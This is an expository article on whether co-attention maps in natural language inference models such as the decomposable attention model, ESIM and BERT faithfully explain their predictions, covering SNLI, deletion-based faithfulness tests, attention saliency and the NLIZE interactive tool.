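# Attention maps as explanations of neural sentence-pair models

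## Sentence-pair models and the attention weights inside them

A sentence-pair model is a neural network that takes two sentences and outputs a label or score for the relation between them, such as whether the second follows from the first. Examples include fact-checking systems, which compare a claim with a piece of evidence, and programs that detect duplicate questions. Many of these models compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that set how much each word of one sentence counts when the network finds the counterpart of a word in the other. An attention map is a picture of these weights, usually a grid with darker cells for larger weights.

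Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published attention maps as explanations of what their models do. In fact-checking, for example, people want to know how a model reached its answer so that they can decide whether to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Whether an attention map tells them this is disputed, and the answer depends on both what the weights do inside the network and what one expects of an explanation.

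### The tasks and two datasets

Most research on attention maps for sentence pairs uses natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, or neutral (the premise leaves the question open). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

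These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes the corpus, which contains 570,152 labelled English sentence pairs. The workers saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The labels depend on both sentences describing the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, so some "correct" answers are judgement calls.

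*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset that adds human explanations to SNLI. Annotators saw each sentence pair and its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a sentence of explanation. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one annotator wrote that holding a stick means using one's hands. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The highlights therefore partly reflect the instructions, which matters when comparing them with attention maps.

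Paraphrase identification is the yes-or-no task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The board dismissed the director on Friday" and "On Friday the director lost her job by decision of the board" would count as paraphrases. Sentence similarity is a matter of degree, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests expressing as a value between 0 and 1. "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a violin" might get 0.6. The architectures carry over from one task to another, so *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018) treats the tasks together.

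### Co-attention in the decomposable attention model

Some sentence-pair models, called Siamese encoders, use the same network to turn each sentence into a vector separately, then compare the two vectors. They have no weights between the words of one sentence and the words of the other, so they produce no cross-sentence map. Co-attention adds those weights. Attention in NLI goes back at least to a 2015 model by Rocktäschel and colleagues, but the cleanest version of the idea is the decomposable attention model, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues proposed in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016).

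They argued that NLI often does not require a representation of the whole sentence. Suppose the premise says that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. To see that "It is sunny outside" contradicts this, you only need to notice that "thunder and lightning" conflicts with "sunny". Researchers call such a link an alignment. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference* that aligned phrases in machine translation mean the same thing, whereas in NLI the term covers any related pair, including conflicting ones.

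The model starts from word vectors: $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the premise and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the hypothesis. A small feed-forward network $F$ transforms each vector, and the dot product of two transformed vectors is the similarity score of the two words:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j)$$

The scores fill a matrix with one row per premise word and one column per hypothesis word. They can be any real numbers. To turn them into weights, the model applies the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. It does this twice, once along each row and once down each column, and uses the weights to average the word vectors of the other sentence. With $s_{ij}$ as shorthand for the exponential of the score $e_{ij}$, the two averages are:

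$$\beta_i = \frac{s_{i1}\, b_1 + \dots + s_{in}\, b_n}{s_{i1} + \dots + s_{in}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_{1j}\, a_1 + \dots + s_{mj}\, a_m}{s_{1j} + \dots + s_{mj}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is a blend of hypothesis words, the soft counterpart of premise word $i$, and $\alpha_j$ is a blend of premise words, the soft counterpart of hypothesis word $j$. A second network $G$ then compares each word with its counterpart, the model sums the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a classifier $H$ produces one score per label:

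$$v_1 = \sum_{i} G([a_i, \beta_i]), \qquad v_2 = \sum_{j} G([b_j, \alpha_j]), \qquad \hat{y} = H([v_1, v_2])$$

Square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. Training adjusts $F$, $G$ and $H$ together using only the correct labels, with no information about which words to align. If sensible alignments appear, they do so because they helped the model predict the labels.

The model labelled 86.3% of the SNLI test pairs correctly with about 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. The best earlier system in the comparison by Parikh and colleagues had the same accuracy with 3.4 million parameters. The model has no information about word order, so it wrongly labels pairs like "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play" as entailment. An optional step, which adds attention among the words of the same sentence with a term for their distance,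 raised accuracy to 86.8% but did not correct that example.

The scores are also unusually easy to interpret because they ignore context. In the basic version, $e_{ij}$ depends only on the two words, so "runs" and "sleeps" get the same score in every pair of sentences that contains them. Other words affect the attention weights only through the softmax.

### A worked example

Suppose the premise is "man runs outside" and the hypothesis is "man sleeps". In this invented example, the hypothesis word "man" has scores of (3, 0, 0) with the three premise words, and "sleeps" has scores of (0, 2, 1). Using the formulas above, the exponentials for "sleeps" are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so its weight on "runs" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. In the other direction, the premise word "runs" has scores of 0 with "man" and 2 with "sleeps". The exponentials are 1 and 7.39, so its weight on "sleeps"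 is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.

| Premise word | Hypothesis word | Score | Weight when the hypothesis word's weights sum to 1 | Weight when the premise word's weights sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| runs | man | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| outside | man | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| man | sleeps | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| runs | sleeps | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| outside | sleeps | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

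So one score matrix yields two attention maps, which can differ a good deal. The pair "outside" and "sleeps" is faint in one map (0.24) and among the darkest cells in the other (0.73). "Outside" has no real counterpart in the hypothesis, but its weights over the two hypothesis words must still sum to 1, and most of the weight goes to "sleeps". Parikh and colleagues put an artificial "NULL" word at the start of each sentence, which can receive such weight instead. If a NULL word in the hypothesis had a score of 2 with "outside", the weight on "sleeps" would drop from 0.73 to 0.24.

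The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so if "sleeps" had scores of (5, 7, 6) instead of (0, 2, 1), its weights over the premise would be the same. In the other map, though, the premise word "man" would put 0.88 of its weight on "sleeps" instead of 0.05. A dark cell means that a pair scores high relative to the alternatives in one direction, which does not by itself show that the two words are similar.

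For the word "sleeps", the comparison network $G$ receives the word's own vector alongside the weighted average 0.09 × "man" + 0.67 × "runs" + 0.24 × "outside". Whether that comparison points to contradiction, and how much it counts in the sum, depends on $G$ and $H$, which the attention map doesn't contain. In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) state that the map shows how the model aligns the two sentences but not how the alignment affects the decision.

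### ESIM: attention over words in context

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which keeps the co-attention step but changes its input and the steps that follow. *Using Prior Knowledge to Guide BERT's Attention in Semantic Textual Matching Tasks* (2021) describes ESIM as one of the strongest sentence-pair models before the transformer BERT. Many studies of attention maps use ESIM.

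First, a bidirectional LSTM runs over each sentence. An LSTM is a recurrent network that goes through a text word by word and carries a memory along, and the bidirectional kind makes one pass from each end. The result is a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it, $\bar a_i$ for the premise and $\bar b_j$ for the hypothesis. The score is their plain dot product, $e_{ij} = \bar a_i^\top \bar b_j$, and the two softmaxes and weighted averages are the same as before, giving counterparts $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_j$. ESIM then spells out the comparison:

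$$m_{a,i} = [\bar a_i;\ \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i - \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i \odot \tilde a_i]$$

with the matching expression for the hypothesis. The sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication element by element. Chen and colleagues included the difference and the product in the hope that they would sharpen relations such as contradiction. A one-layer network compresses these vectors, a second bidirectional LSTM goes through them in sentence order, and the model takes both the average and the maximum over the words of each sentence before a final classifier chooses the label.

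ESIM reached 88.0% on SNLI. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of it one at a time. Accuracy fell to 87.2% without each premise word's weights over the hypothesis, and to 86.5% without each hypothesis word's weights over the premise. Both directions contribute, so a figure that shows only one of the two maps omits something the model uses, although the model still does well with a single direction. Replacing the first LSTM with a network without context lowered accuracy to 86.3%, about as much as removing the hypothesis words' weights.

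That LSTM also makes the attention map harder to interpret. In the basic decomposable model, the cell for "runs" and "sleeps" is computed from those two words alone, but in ESIM it is computed from two vectors that also carry information from the rest of their sentences, so a large weight on the position of "sleeps" may be partly due to "man". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons, suspect that this mixing is a large part of why attention weights often fail to explain which input words mattered.

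### How weights become heatmaps

Three different objects go by the name of attention map in this literature, and findings about one do not automatically hold for the others.

The simplest form of attention uses a single weight vector. The network computes one vector per word, then combines them in a weighted average, with one weight per word. DeYoung and colleagues used this kind of attention on top of BERT and an LSTM. The heatmap is the text with each word shaded by its weight. It can highlight "runs" and "sleeps" but cannot link them.

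Co-attention gives a word-by-word matrix, which is drawn as a heatmap with one sentence along each side. An average SNLI premise has about 14 tokens and an average hypothesis about 8, so a typical heatmap has a little over a hundred cells. The person drawing it has to choose whether to show the raw scores or one of the two sets of normalised weights. Chen and colleagues put the premise on the horizontal axis and use darker shades for greater values, but they do not specify in the caption which quantity the shades represent. Jiang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing the two normalised matrices separately, as $A^P$ and $A^H$.

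One can also reduce a grid to a single row by adding up the weight each word receives. In the worked example, the hypothesis words together put 1.00 on the premise word "man", 0.71 on "runs" and 0.29 on "outside". The shared word "man" receives the most weight, even though the contradiction depends on "runs".

A cross-encoder such as BERT takes both sentences as one joined text, with a marker at the start and one after each sentence. Every token has weights over every token, including those of its own sentence and the markers. For the example pair, this gives 8 tokens and a matrix of 64 cells, of which only 12 connect a premise word with a hypothesis word. Jiang and colleagues locate these 12 cells in two rectangular blocks of the matrix, one for each direction. The rows of a block do not sum to 1, because some of each word's weight goes to its own sentence and the markers. The standard BERT-base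 model has 12 layers with 12 such matrices each, 144 in all. A heatmap may show a single matrix, an average over several, or just the cross-sentence blocks. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) derives both a score per word and a score per word pair from the attention in one BERT model, so the same prediction can have more than one attention explanation.

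### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They criticize many papers for blurring the two. This is easy to do with a heatmap, because the obvious way to judge one is to look at it and ask whether it makes sense.

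An attention map can be a plausible explanation of a model's answer without being a faithful one. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradicted hypotheses, and Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model with no access to the premise still gets 67% of the labels right. A model that had learned this shortcut completely would output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentioned sleep. Its attention map for the example pair might still have a dark cell at "runs" and "sleeps", which a reader would find reasonable. But the model would give the same label if the premise were "man lies in bed", so the word "runs" had no effect on its answer.

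In the reverse case, a model might have learned from a quirk of its training data to label a pair neutral whenever the hypothesis ends with a full stop. An explanation that shades only the full stop would be fully faithful, but most people would take it for a software error.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject using correct labels to measure faithfulness, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. They single out attention, which researchers had treated as interpretable by design, and argue that its interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it.

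Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires assumptions, because nobody knows the model's true reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that published tests tend to leave these assumptions unstated. One is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Another is that similar inputs and outputs should have similar explanations. Tests of heatmaps usually rely on the assumptions that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this last assumption, and it looks especially shaky for sentence pairs, where, for example, "runs" contributes to a contradiction only because "sleeps" is in the other sentence. They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always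 be found. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

### Deleting words and keeping words

The two most common tests change the input to check whether the model relied on the words that a heatmap highlights. DeYoung and colleagues gave the tests their standard form. Let $m(x)_y$ be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label $y$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest.

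$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_y - m(x \setminus r)_y, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_y - m(r)_y$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's predicted probability falls when the top-ranked words are deleted, so a larger value is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words are kept, so a smaller value is better. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the example pair and the explanation ranks "runs" and "sleeps" highest. Deleting both leaves "man outside" and "man", and if the probability drops to 0.30, the comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the probability is 0.85 when only "runs" and "sleeps" are kept, the sufficiency is 0.05. The explanation would do well on both tests.

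Attention weights are continuous, so evaluators must decide how many words count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as human annotators highlight on average in the dataset, or average the result over cut-offs at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. They also report scores for random rankings, which are needed to interpret the results. On e-SNLI, averaged over the cut-offs, the attention ranking of their single-vector model scored 0.105 for comprehensiveness, barely better than the 0.081 for random rankings. For sufficiency, where lower is better, it scored 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random rankings. Attention therefore did poorly in that model, but the test covered only one weight per word, not the co-attention grid. The texts were also only about 16 tokens long, so the two smallest cut-offs amount to less than one word.

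Other authors define the scores differently. Sun and colleagues count how often the label changes after deletion and how often it stays the same when only the top words remain, so a higher sufficiency is better in their results. To test word pairs, they delete or keep the words in the top-ranked pairs, using the same number of words for every type of explanation. Jiang and colleagues leave the text unchanged. They set all but selected cells of the attention matrices to zero and measure how much the model's output scores change, which is closer to testing the alignments themselves.

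Neither test measures faithfulness directly. A premise such as "man runs and jogs outside" contains the decisive information twice, so deleting "runs" may change nothing even if the model relies on it. More generally, altered inputs such as "runs" paired with "sleeps" are unlike the caption pairs in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the deletion causes the change in a given model's output. They object that the model never learned from data how to handle such fragments, so its output for them depends heavily on factors such as the random starting values of its parameters, which people who read the score do not expect it to reflect. They propose adding a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered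 accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, including SNLI, and it means that the tests now apply to a slightly different model.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) randomly masks parts of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance score, instead of deleting whole words. This keeps the input closer to normal text. It also uses the scores themselves, whereas full deletion cannot distinguish between two explanations that select the same words but weight them differently.

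Comparing averaged deletion scores between models also requires care, because the highest and lowest scores a model can produce depend on its inner workings, as *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates with toy models. A higher score for ESIM's attention than for BERT's could therefore come mostly from the models' different ranges, not from better explanations. The paper's normalised score corrects for this but requires considerable computation. Normalising does not change how explanation methods rank within one model.

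## Reading the heatmaps of single examples

For several years after the first attention maps for NLI, until deletion tests appeared, researchers mostly evaluated attention by drawing a heatmap and looking at it. *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (2018) describes this as the most widely used technique of its time because it was simple, but calls it better for visualisation than for analysis. The practice came from machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had drawn the weights between English and French words. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points out a spurious link in one of their maps.

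### The first maps for sentence pairs

In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (2015), Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues brought the practice to NLI. Their simplest model has no attention. One LSTM reads the premise, and a second reads the hypothesis, starting from the first one's final memory. A classifier predicts the label from the second LSTM's last output vector. This model reached 80.9% accuracy on SNLI, but it must store the whole premise in one memory vector.

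Attention gives the model access to the first LSTM's output vector at every premise word. Accuracy rose to 82.3% when the model computed a single set of weights over the premise at the end of the hypothesis, and to 83.5% when it computed a new set at every hypothesis word, which Rocktäschel and colleagues call word-by-word attention.

Let $y_1, \dots, y_L$ be the output vectors of the premise words and $h_t$ the second LSTM's output vector at hypothesis word $t$. The word-by-word model gives each premise word $i$ a score, turns the scores into weights $\lambda_{ti}$ with a softmax over the premise words, and updates a running summary $r_t$ of the premise:

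$$e_{ti} = w^\top \tanh(W^y y_i + W^h h_t + W^r r_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \lambda_{t1}\, y_1 + \dots + \lambda_{tL}\, y_L + \tanh(W^t r_{t-1})$$

The model learns the vector $w$ and the matrices $W$ during training. The heatmap shows the weights $\lambda_{ti}$, with one set per hypothesis word. It covers only attention from the hypothesis to the premise. A version with attention in both directions did slightly worse, at 83.2%.

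Rocktäschel and colleagues hand-picked the examples in their figures from ten random validation-set pairs per model. The word-by-word maps matched "trashcan" with "garbage can", "aircraft" with "airplane", and "kids" with both "boy" and "girl". They also connected "snow" with "outside" and "mother" with "adult", which takes some world knowledge. An uninformative clause about a rope leading out of the garbage can got little weight. The maps with a single set of weights were good on short premises. In one pair, the weight went to "pink", the colour of a coat, not "yellow", the colour of a toy. On longer premises, the weights were more even.

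One of the published maps is a failure. Its two sentences are unrelated, and most of the attention weight went to function words.

A single map is enough to establish that the model learned to match certain words, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. The model had no information about which words belong together, so a dark cell at "trashcan" and "garbage can" means that it learned to connect them. But a pattern that occurs in only one pair out of five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once among ten random pairs, and an author who picks from those ten can print it.

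The maps are weaker evidence about the label. Rocktäschel and colleagues warn that interpretations of attention weights "have to be taken with care", and the reason is in their last equation, which produces the vector for the classifier:

$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r_N + W^x h_N)$$

The summary $r_N$ depends on the attention weights, but the vector $h_N$, the second LSTM's last output, reaches the classifier without passing through the attention step. It can contain information about both sentences because the second LSTM started from the memory of the premise. The model without attention classified 80.9% of the pairs correctly using only a vector of this kind. For the unrelated sentences, Rocktäschel and colleagues suspect that $h_N$ dominated the prediction. It could also dominate the prediction for a pair with a sensible map, without changing how the map looks.

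Two equally dark cells in different rows may also have very different effects on the label. In the equations, only the weights at the last hypothesis word enter $r_N$ directly, while the weights at earlier words first pass through the tanh term one or more times.

### Mismatches and the NULL word

Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, kept the word-by-word weights but added a third LSTM, the match-LSTM. At each hypothesis word, it takes as input the weighted average of the premise joined to the hypothesis word's own vector. The label depends only on the match-LSTM's last output. The hypothesis LSTM no longer starts from the memory of the premise, so the premise can affect the label only through the weighted averages. The hypothesis can affect the label whatever the weights are, because its vectors enter the match-LSTM directly.

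The model reached 86.1% on SNLI. When both models used vectors of the same size, it scored 85.7%, and Wang and Jiang's implementation of the earlier word-by-word model scored 82.6%.

They also added a NULL word, represented by a vector of zeros, to the premise, and Parikh and colleagues later added one to both sentences. The maps from the earlier paper show one premise, "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow", with three hypotheses. In the entailed hypothesis, about an animal playing outside in cold weather, "animal" aligns with "dog", "toy" with "Frisbee" and "cold weather" with "snow". In the neutral one, about a pet playing fetch with its owner, "pet" aligns with "dog" and "owner" with NULL.

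The third hypothesis is a contradiction: "A cat washed his face and whiskers with his front paw." "Cat" is matched with "dog" and "washed" with "jumping", while "face" and "whiskers" are matched with NULL. Wang and Jiang concede that these matches may look like mistakes. They argue that "dog" is the best available match for "cat" and that the mismatch between the two signals the contradiction. A dark cell can therefore indicate agreement ("animal" and "dog") or conflict ("cat" and "dog"). The shading is the same in both cases, so the reader has to tell them apart by knowing what the words mean.

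Wang and Jiang also examined the forget gates of the match-LSTM to find out what the model does with a mismatch. These gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the memory survives each step. In the cat example, the gates stay high from the word "his" onwards, which Wang and Jiang interpret as the model keeping earlier mismatches in memory. They propose that the model keeps mismatches, drops good matches, and predicts entailment if no important mismatch is in memory at the end.

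This is a hypothesis about how matches lead to labels, and they checked it on more than three examples. Across the test data, the forget gates averaged 0.446 for entailment pairs, 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradiction pairs. The order fits the hypothesis, but the standard deviations range from 0.123 to 0.170, so the gate values for the three labels overlap heavily.

In the cat example, a model could also use "cat" as a shortcut, like "sleeping", and still align it with "dog". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that "cat" occurs 49 times in the SNLI hypotheses it examines, and that a hypothesis with this word is labeled contradiction with a probability of 0.84. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) finds that entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words like "animal" and "outdoors", probably because crowdworkers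 replaced a specific word in the premise with a broader one. A model may therefore predict entailment because of "animal" even when the map shows a sensible link between "animal" and "dog". The map of the original pair can't show whether the model used "cat" as a shortcut, but one could test this by putting a cat in the premise as well and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Comparing the maps of two models

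Researchers have also used maps as evidence that one model is better than another. Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues (2018) built *DR-BiLSTM* by modifying ESIM so that the LSTM reads each sentence after reading the other, which means the vectors that enter the attention step already reflect both sentences. The model's accuracy on SNLI was 88.5%, against 88.0% for ESIM. They report that ESIM's attention is "somewhat uniform" over most word pairs, while their model's attention concentrates on specific parts of the sentences, and they credit this sharper attention for gains on sentences with negation and quantifiers.

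The gains are small in absolute terms. On pairs with negation, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but these pairs make up only 2.1% of the test set, or about 206 pairs, so the gain is roughly seven more correct answers. ESIM did better on pairs in which either sentence has more than 20 tokens (92.2% against 91.3%), where one might expect focused attention to help most.

The side-by-side maps cover four pairs, and in all four the new model is right and ESIM is wrong. In one, the premise describes a horse that has fallen on the grass, the hypothesis says it is riding gallantly through the grass, and ESIM predicts entailment. Flat attention may have caused that error, but without maps of pairs that ESIM gets right, readers can't tell whether its attention is flatter when it fails.

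Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues also infer a cause from a single map. In the premise, a "Male" in a blue jacket "decides to lay the grass", and in the hypothesis, a "guy" in yellow is rolling on it. The map is dark where "Male" meets "guy" and where "decides" and "lay" meet "rolling". They write that this attention leads the model to the correct label, contradiction. But the match between "Male" and "guy" would fit entailment just as well, and many people would point to "blue" and "yellow" as the conflict. The map shows that the model aligned the verbs, but the claim that this alignment led to the label is an interpretation.

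A more informative set of maps compares misspelled sentences with corrected ones, so the input at least varies. The model wrongly predicts contradiction for the premise "Two daschunds play with a red ball" and the hypothesis "Two dogs playing together". When the spelling is corrected, the attention to that word changes and the model predicts entailment. But the correction also replaces the vector of an unknown word with a meaningful one, which affects both the attention weights and the comparison step, so the new label could come from either.

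### Three labels, nearly the same map

Six months after the DR-BiLSTM paper, Ghaeini and colleagues published an objection to this use of heatmaps. They trained an ESIM model with vectors of size 50 (ESIM-50) and gave it the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses: the kid is taking a nap in the garden (contradiction), is having fun in the garden with her family (neutral), or is having fun in the garden (entailment). ESIM-50 labelled all three correctly, yet its three attention maps were fairly similar. If similar maps can accompany all three labels, a reader can't tell from a map why the model chose a particular label.

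ESIM's design makes this result unsurprising. The model encodes each sentence separately, so the premise vectors are identical in all three cases. Most of the hypothesis words are also the same. Six of the nine words in the nap hypothesis also occur in the entailed one, and with a seven-word premise they account for 42 of the heatmap's 63 cells. The context-sensitive LSTM can change the scores in those cells, but there is no strong reason it should, because "kid" matches "kid" and "garden" matches "garden" in every case.

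The few remaining cells differ in content. In one map "playing" is paired with "nap", and in another with "fun". Even if the weights were exactly the same, the model would compare "playing" with a different vector in each case, and the later layers could turn that difference into a different label. A person looking at the map does something similar, using their knowledge of English to see that playing excludes napping. Attention maps may be so persuasive because the reader supplies the step from the match to the label and can easily assume that the model took the same step.

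The objection therefore counts against the map as an explanation of the label, but it does not prove that attention is unimportant to the model. The evidence for it is also limited, because Ghaeini and colleagues judged the similarity by eye instead of measuring the distance between the maps. They state that the similarities are "often the same regardless of the decision", but they illustrate this with only one premise and one model, so their figures don't establish how often it happens.

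### Attention saliency

As a remedy, Ghaeini and colleagues proposed attention saliency, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each similarity score. Let $S(y)$ be the score of the predicted label $y$, and $e_{ij}$ the similarity score of premise word $i$ and hypothesis word $j$ before the softmax. The saliency of the pair is

$$\left| \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}} \right|$$

The derivative describes how the label's score changes when the similarity of these two words changes very slightly and all other inputs to the attention step stay fixed. It depends on the network's later layers, so it can differ between two examples with the same attention map.

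| Hypothesis | Label | Alignments with the highest saliency |
|---|---|---|
| A kid is taking a nap in the garden | Contradiction | "is playing" with "taking a nap"; "in a garden" |
| A kid is having fun in the garden with her family | Neutral | "kid" with "her family" |
| A kid is having fun in the garden | Entailment | "kid is playing" with "is having fun" |

Most of these results are what one would hope for, since the family is the only new information in the neutral hypothesis and the nap conflicts with playing. The high saliency of "in a garden" in the contradiction is harder to understand, because the sentences agree on the location. Taking the absolute value makes it harder still, because we can no longer tell whether a closer match would raise or lower the contradiction score.

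Ghaeini and colleagues used a second comparison to show that two models can also differ when their attention maps are similar. The hypothesis is "A man ordered a book". One premise says that John ordered a book from Amazon, and the other says that Mary did. ESIM-50 predicts neutral for both. ESIM-300, the same architecture with larger vectors, correctly predicts entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. The attention maps of the two models look alike, including the cells that link "man" with the names. In the saliency maps, ESIM-50 depends mostly on the alignment of "ordered", while ESIM-300 depends more on the alignment of "man" with "John" or "Mary". On this account, both models align "man" with the name, but only the larger one uses that alignment in its prediction.

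Writing out the derivative for ESIM shows how saliency is related to the attention map. Let $p_{ij}$ be the weight of the pair when premise word $i$'s weights sum to 1, and $q_{ij}$ the weight when hypothesis word $j$'s weights sum to 1. As before, $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_j$ are the word vectors, and $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are their soft counterparts from the other sentence. The chain rule gives

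$$\frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}} = p_{ij}\,(\bar b_j - \tilde a_i)^\top \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial \tilde a_i} + q_{ij}\,(\bar a_i - \tilde b_j)^\top \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial \tilde b_j}$$

Each term contains an attention weight, so a pair with almost no weight in either direction has almost no saliency. Each term also contains the soft counterpart's effect on the decision, which the attention map does not show.

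At the other extreme, when hypothesis word $j$ puts nearly all its weight on premise word $i$, its counterpart $\tilde b_j$ nearly equals $\bar a_i$, and the difference in brackets almost vanishes. The product of the weight and this difference shrinks in proportion to $q_{ij}(1 - q_{ij})$, which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.67 but only 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. A slight change in the score then barely changes the alignment, so a pair that the model aligns with near certainty in both directions can have very low saliency even if the label depends on it.

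Ghaeini and colleagues judged the saliency maps by whether the highlighted words made sense, as others had judged attention maps. They did not test whether the salient pairs were the ones the model relied on. Jiang and colleagues later found that gradient-based scores over word pairs were the least faithful of the methods they compared.

They applied the same idea to ESIM's LSTM gates. For the neutral hypothesis, saliency was concentrated on "with her family". For the contradiction, the second LSTM, which runs after the attention step, depended mainly on "nap". The model may have noticed a conflict with "playing", but the result is equally consistent with a shortcut, because *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists "nap" among the 50 words most associated with contradiction in SNLI. Models do learn such shortcuts. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018)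 measured word importance in a model trained on SNLI and found that, in one example, "sleeping" was extremely important but other words that the contradiction requires were not.

### Changing the input or the weights by hand

A static map doesn't show how the prediction would change if the alignment were different. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool for testing such changes in the decomposable attention model. The tool shows the attention weights as a matrix and as lines between the words of the two sentences, and the prediction as a point in a triangle with one corner per label. The user can edit the sentences or have the tool replace nouns and verbs with synonyms. The user can also click on a cell of the matrix and change its weight with a slider. The tool then rescales the row to sum to 1 and computes a new prediction.

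This turns reading an example into a small experiment. In one case, the premise is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis is "A woman is drinking green tea". The model predicts entailment, and the map shows that it has aligned the two occurrences of "green", although one describes the jacket and the other the tea. When the user sets that alignment to zero, the prediction changes to neutral, which is correct. The edit doesn't perfectly isolate the alignment, because the rescaling moves the removed weight to other words. But it supports the claim that the alignment affected the label for this pair, which the original map could not.

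In another example, the alignment is only part of the problem. The premise describes a child making a snowball in a large pile of snow, and the hypothesis has the same content but uses "heap" instead of "pile". The model predicts neutral and fails to align the two words. Aligning them by hand moves the prediction only to the boundary between neutral and entailment. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully treat "heap" and "pile" as synonyms, which suggests a problem in its word vectors or its encoder.

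A sensible heatmap doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and the model can also be right when its heatmap is poor. For "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and "sisters sit next to their bikes", it correctly predicts neutral even though it aligns "taking" with "next", which makes no sense.

NLIZE can also change the model itself. The user assigns the correct label to a pair, and the tool looks for new parameters $W'$ that fit this label while staying close to the original parameters $W_o$. It does so by minimising

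$$C\,J(W') + \lVert W' - W_o \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the model's error on the pair and $C$ sets how much the error counts relative to the size of the change. The user can restrict the update to the encoder, the attention stage or the classifier, or to any combination of them, which gives seven options. In the example that Liu and colleagues describe, six of them corrected the prediction, and the only one that failed was updating the attention stage alone. The NLP experts who worked with them suggested that attention combines word meanings but does not create them, so it has less power to correct a label. That is a reasonable reading, but it rests on one sentence pair.

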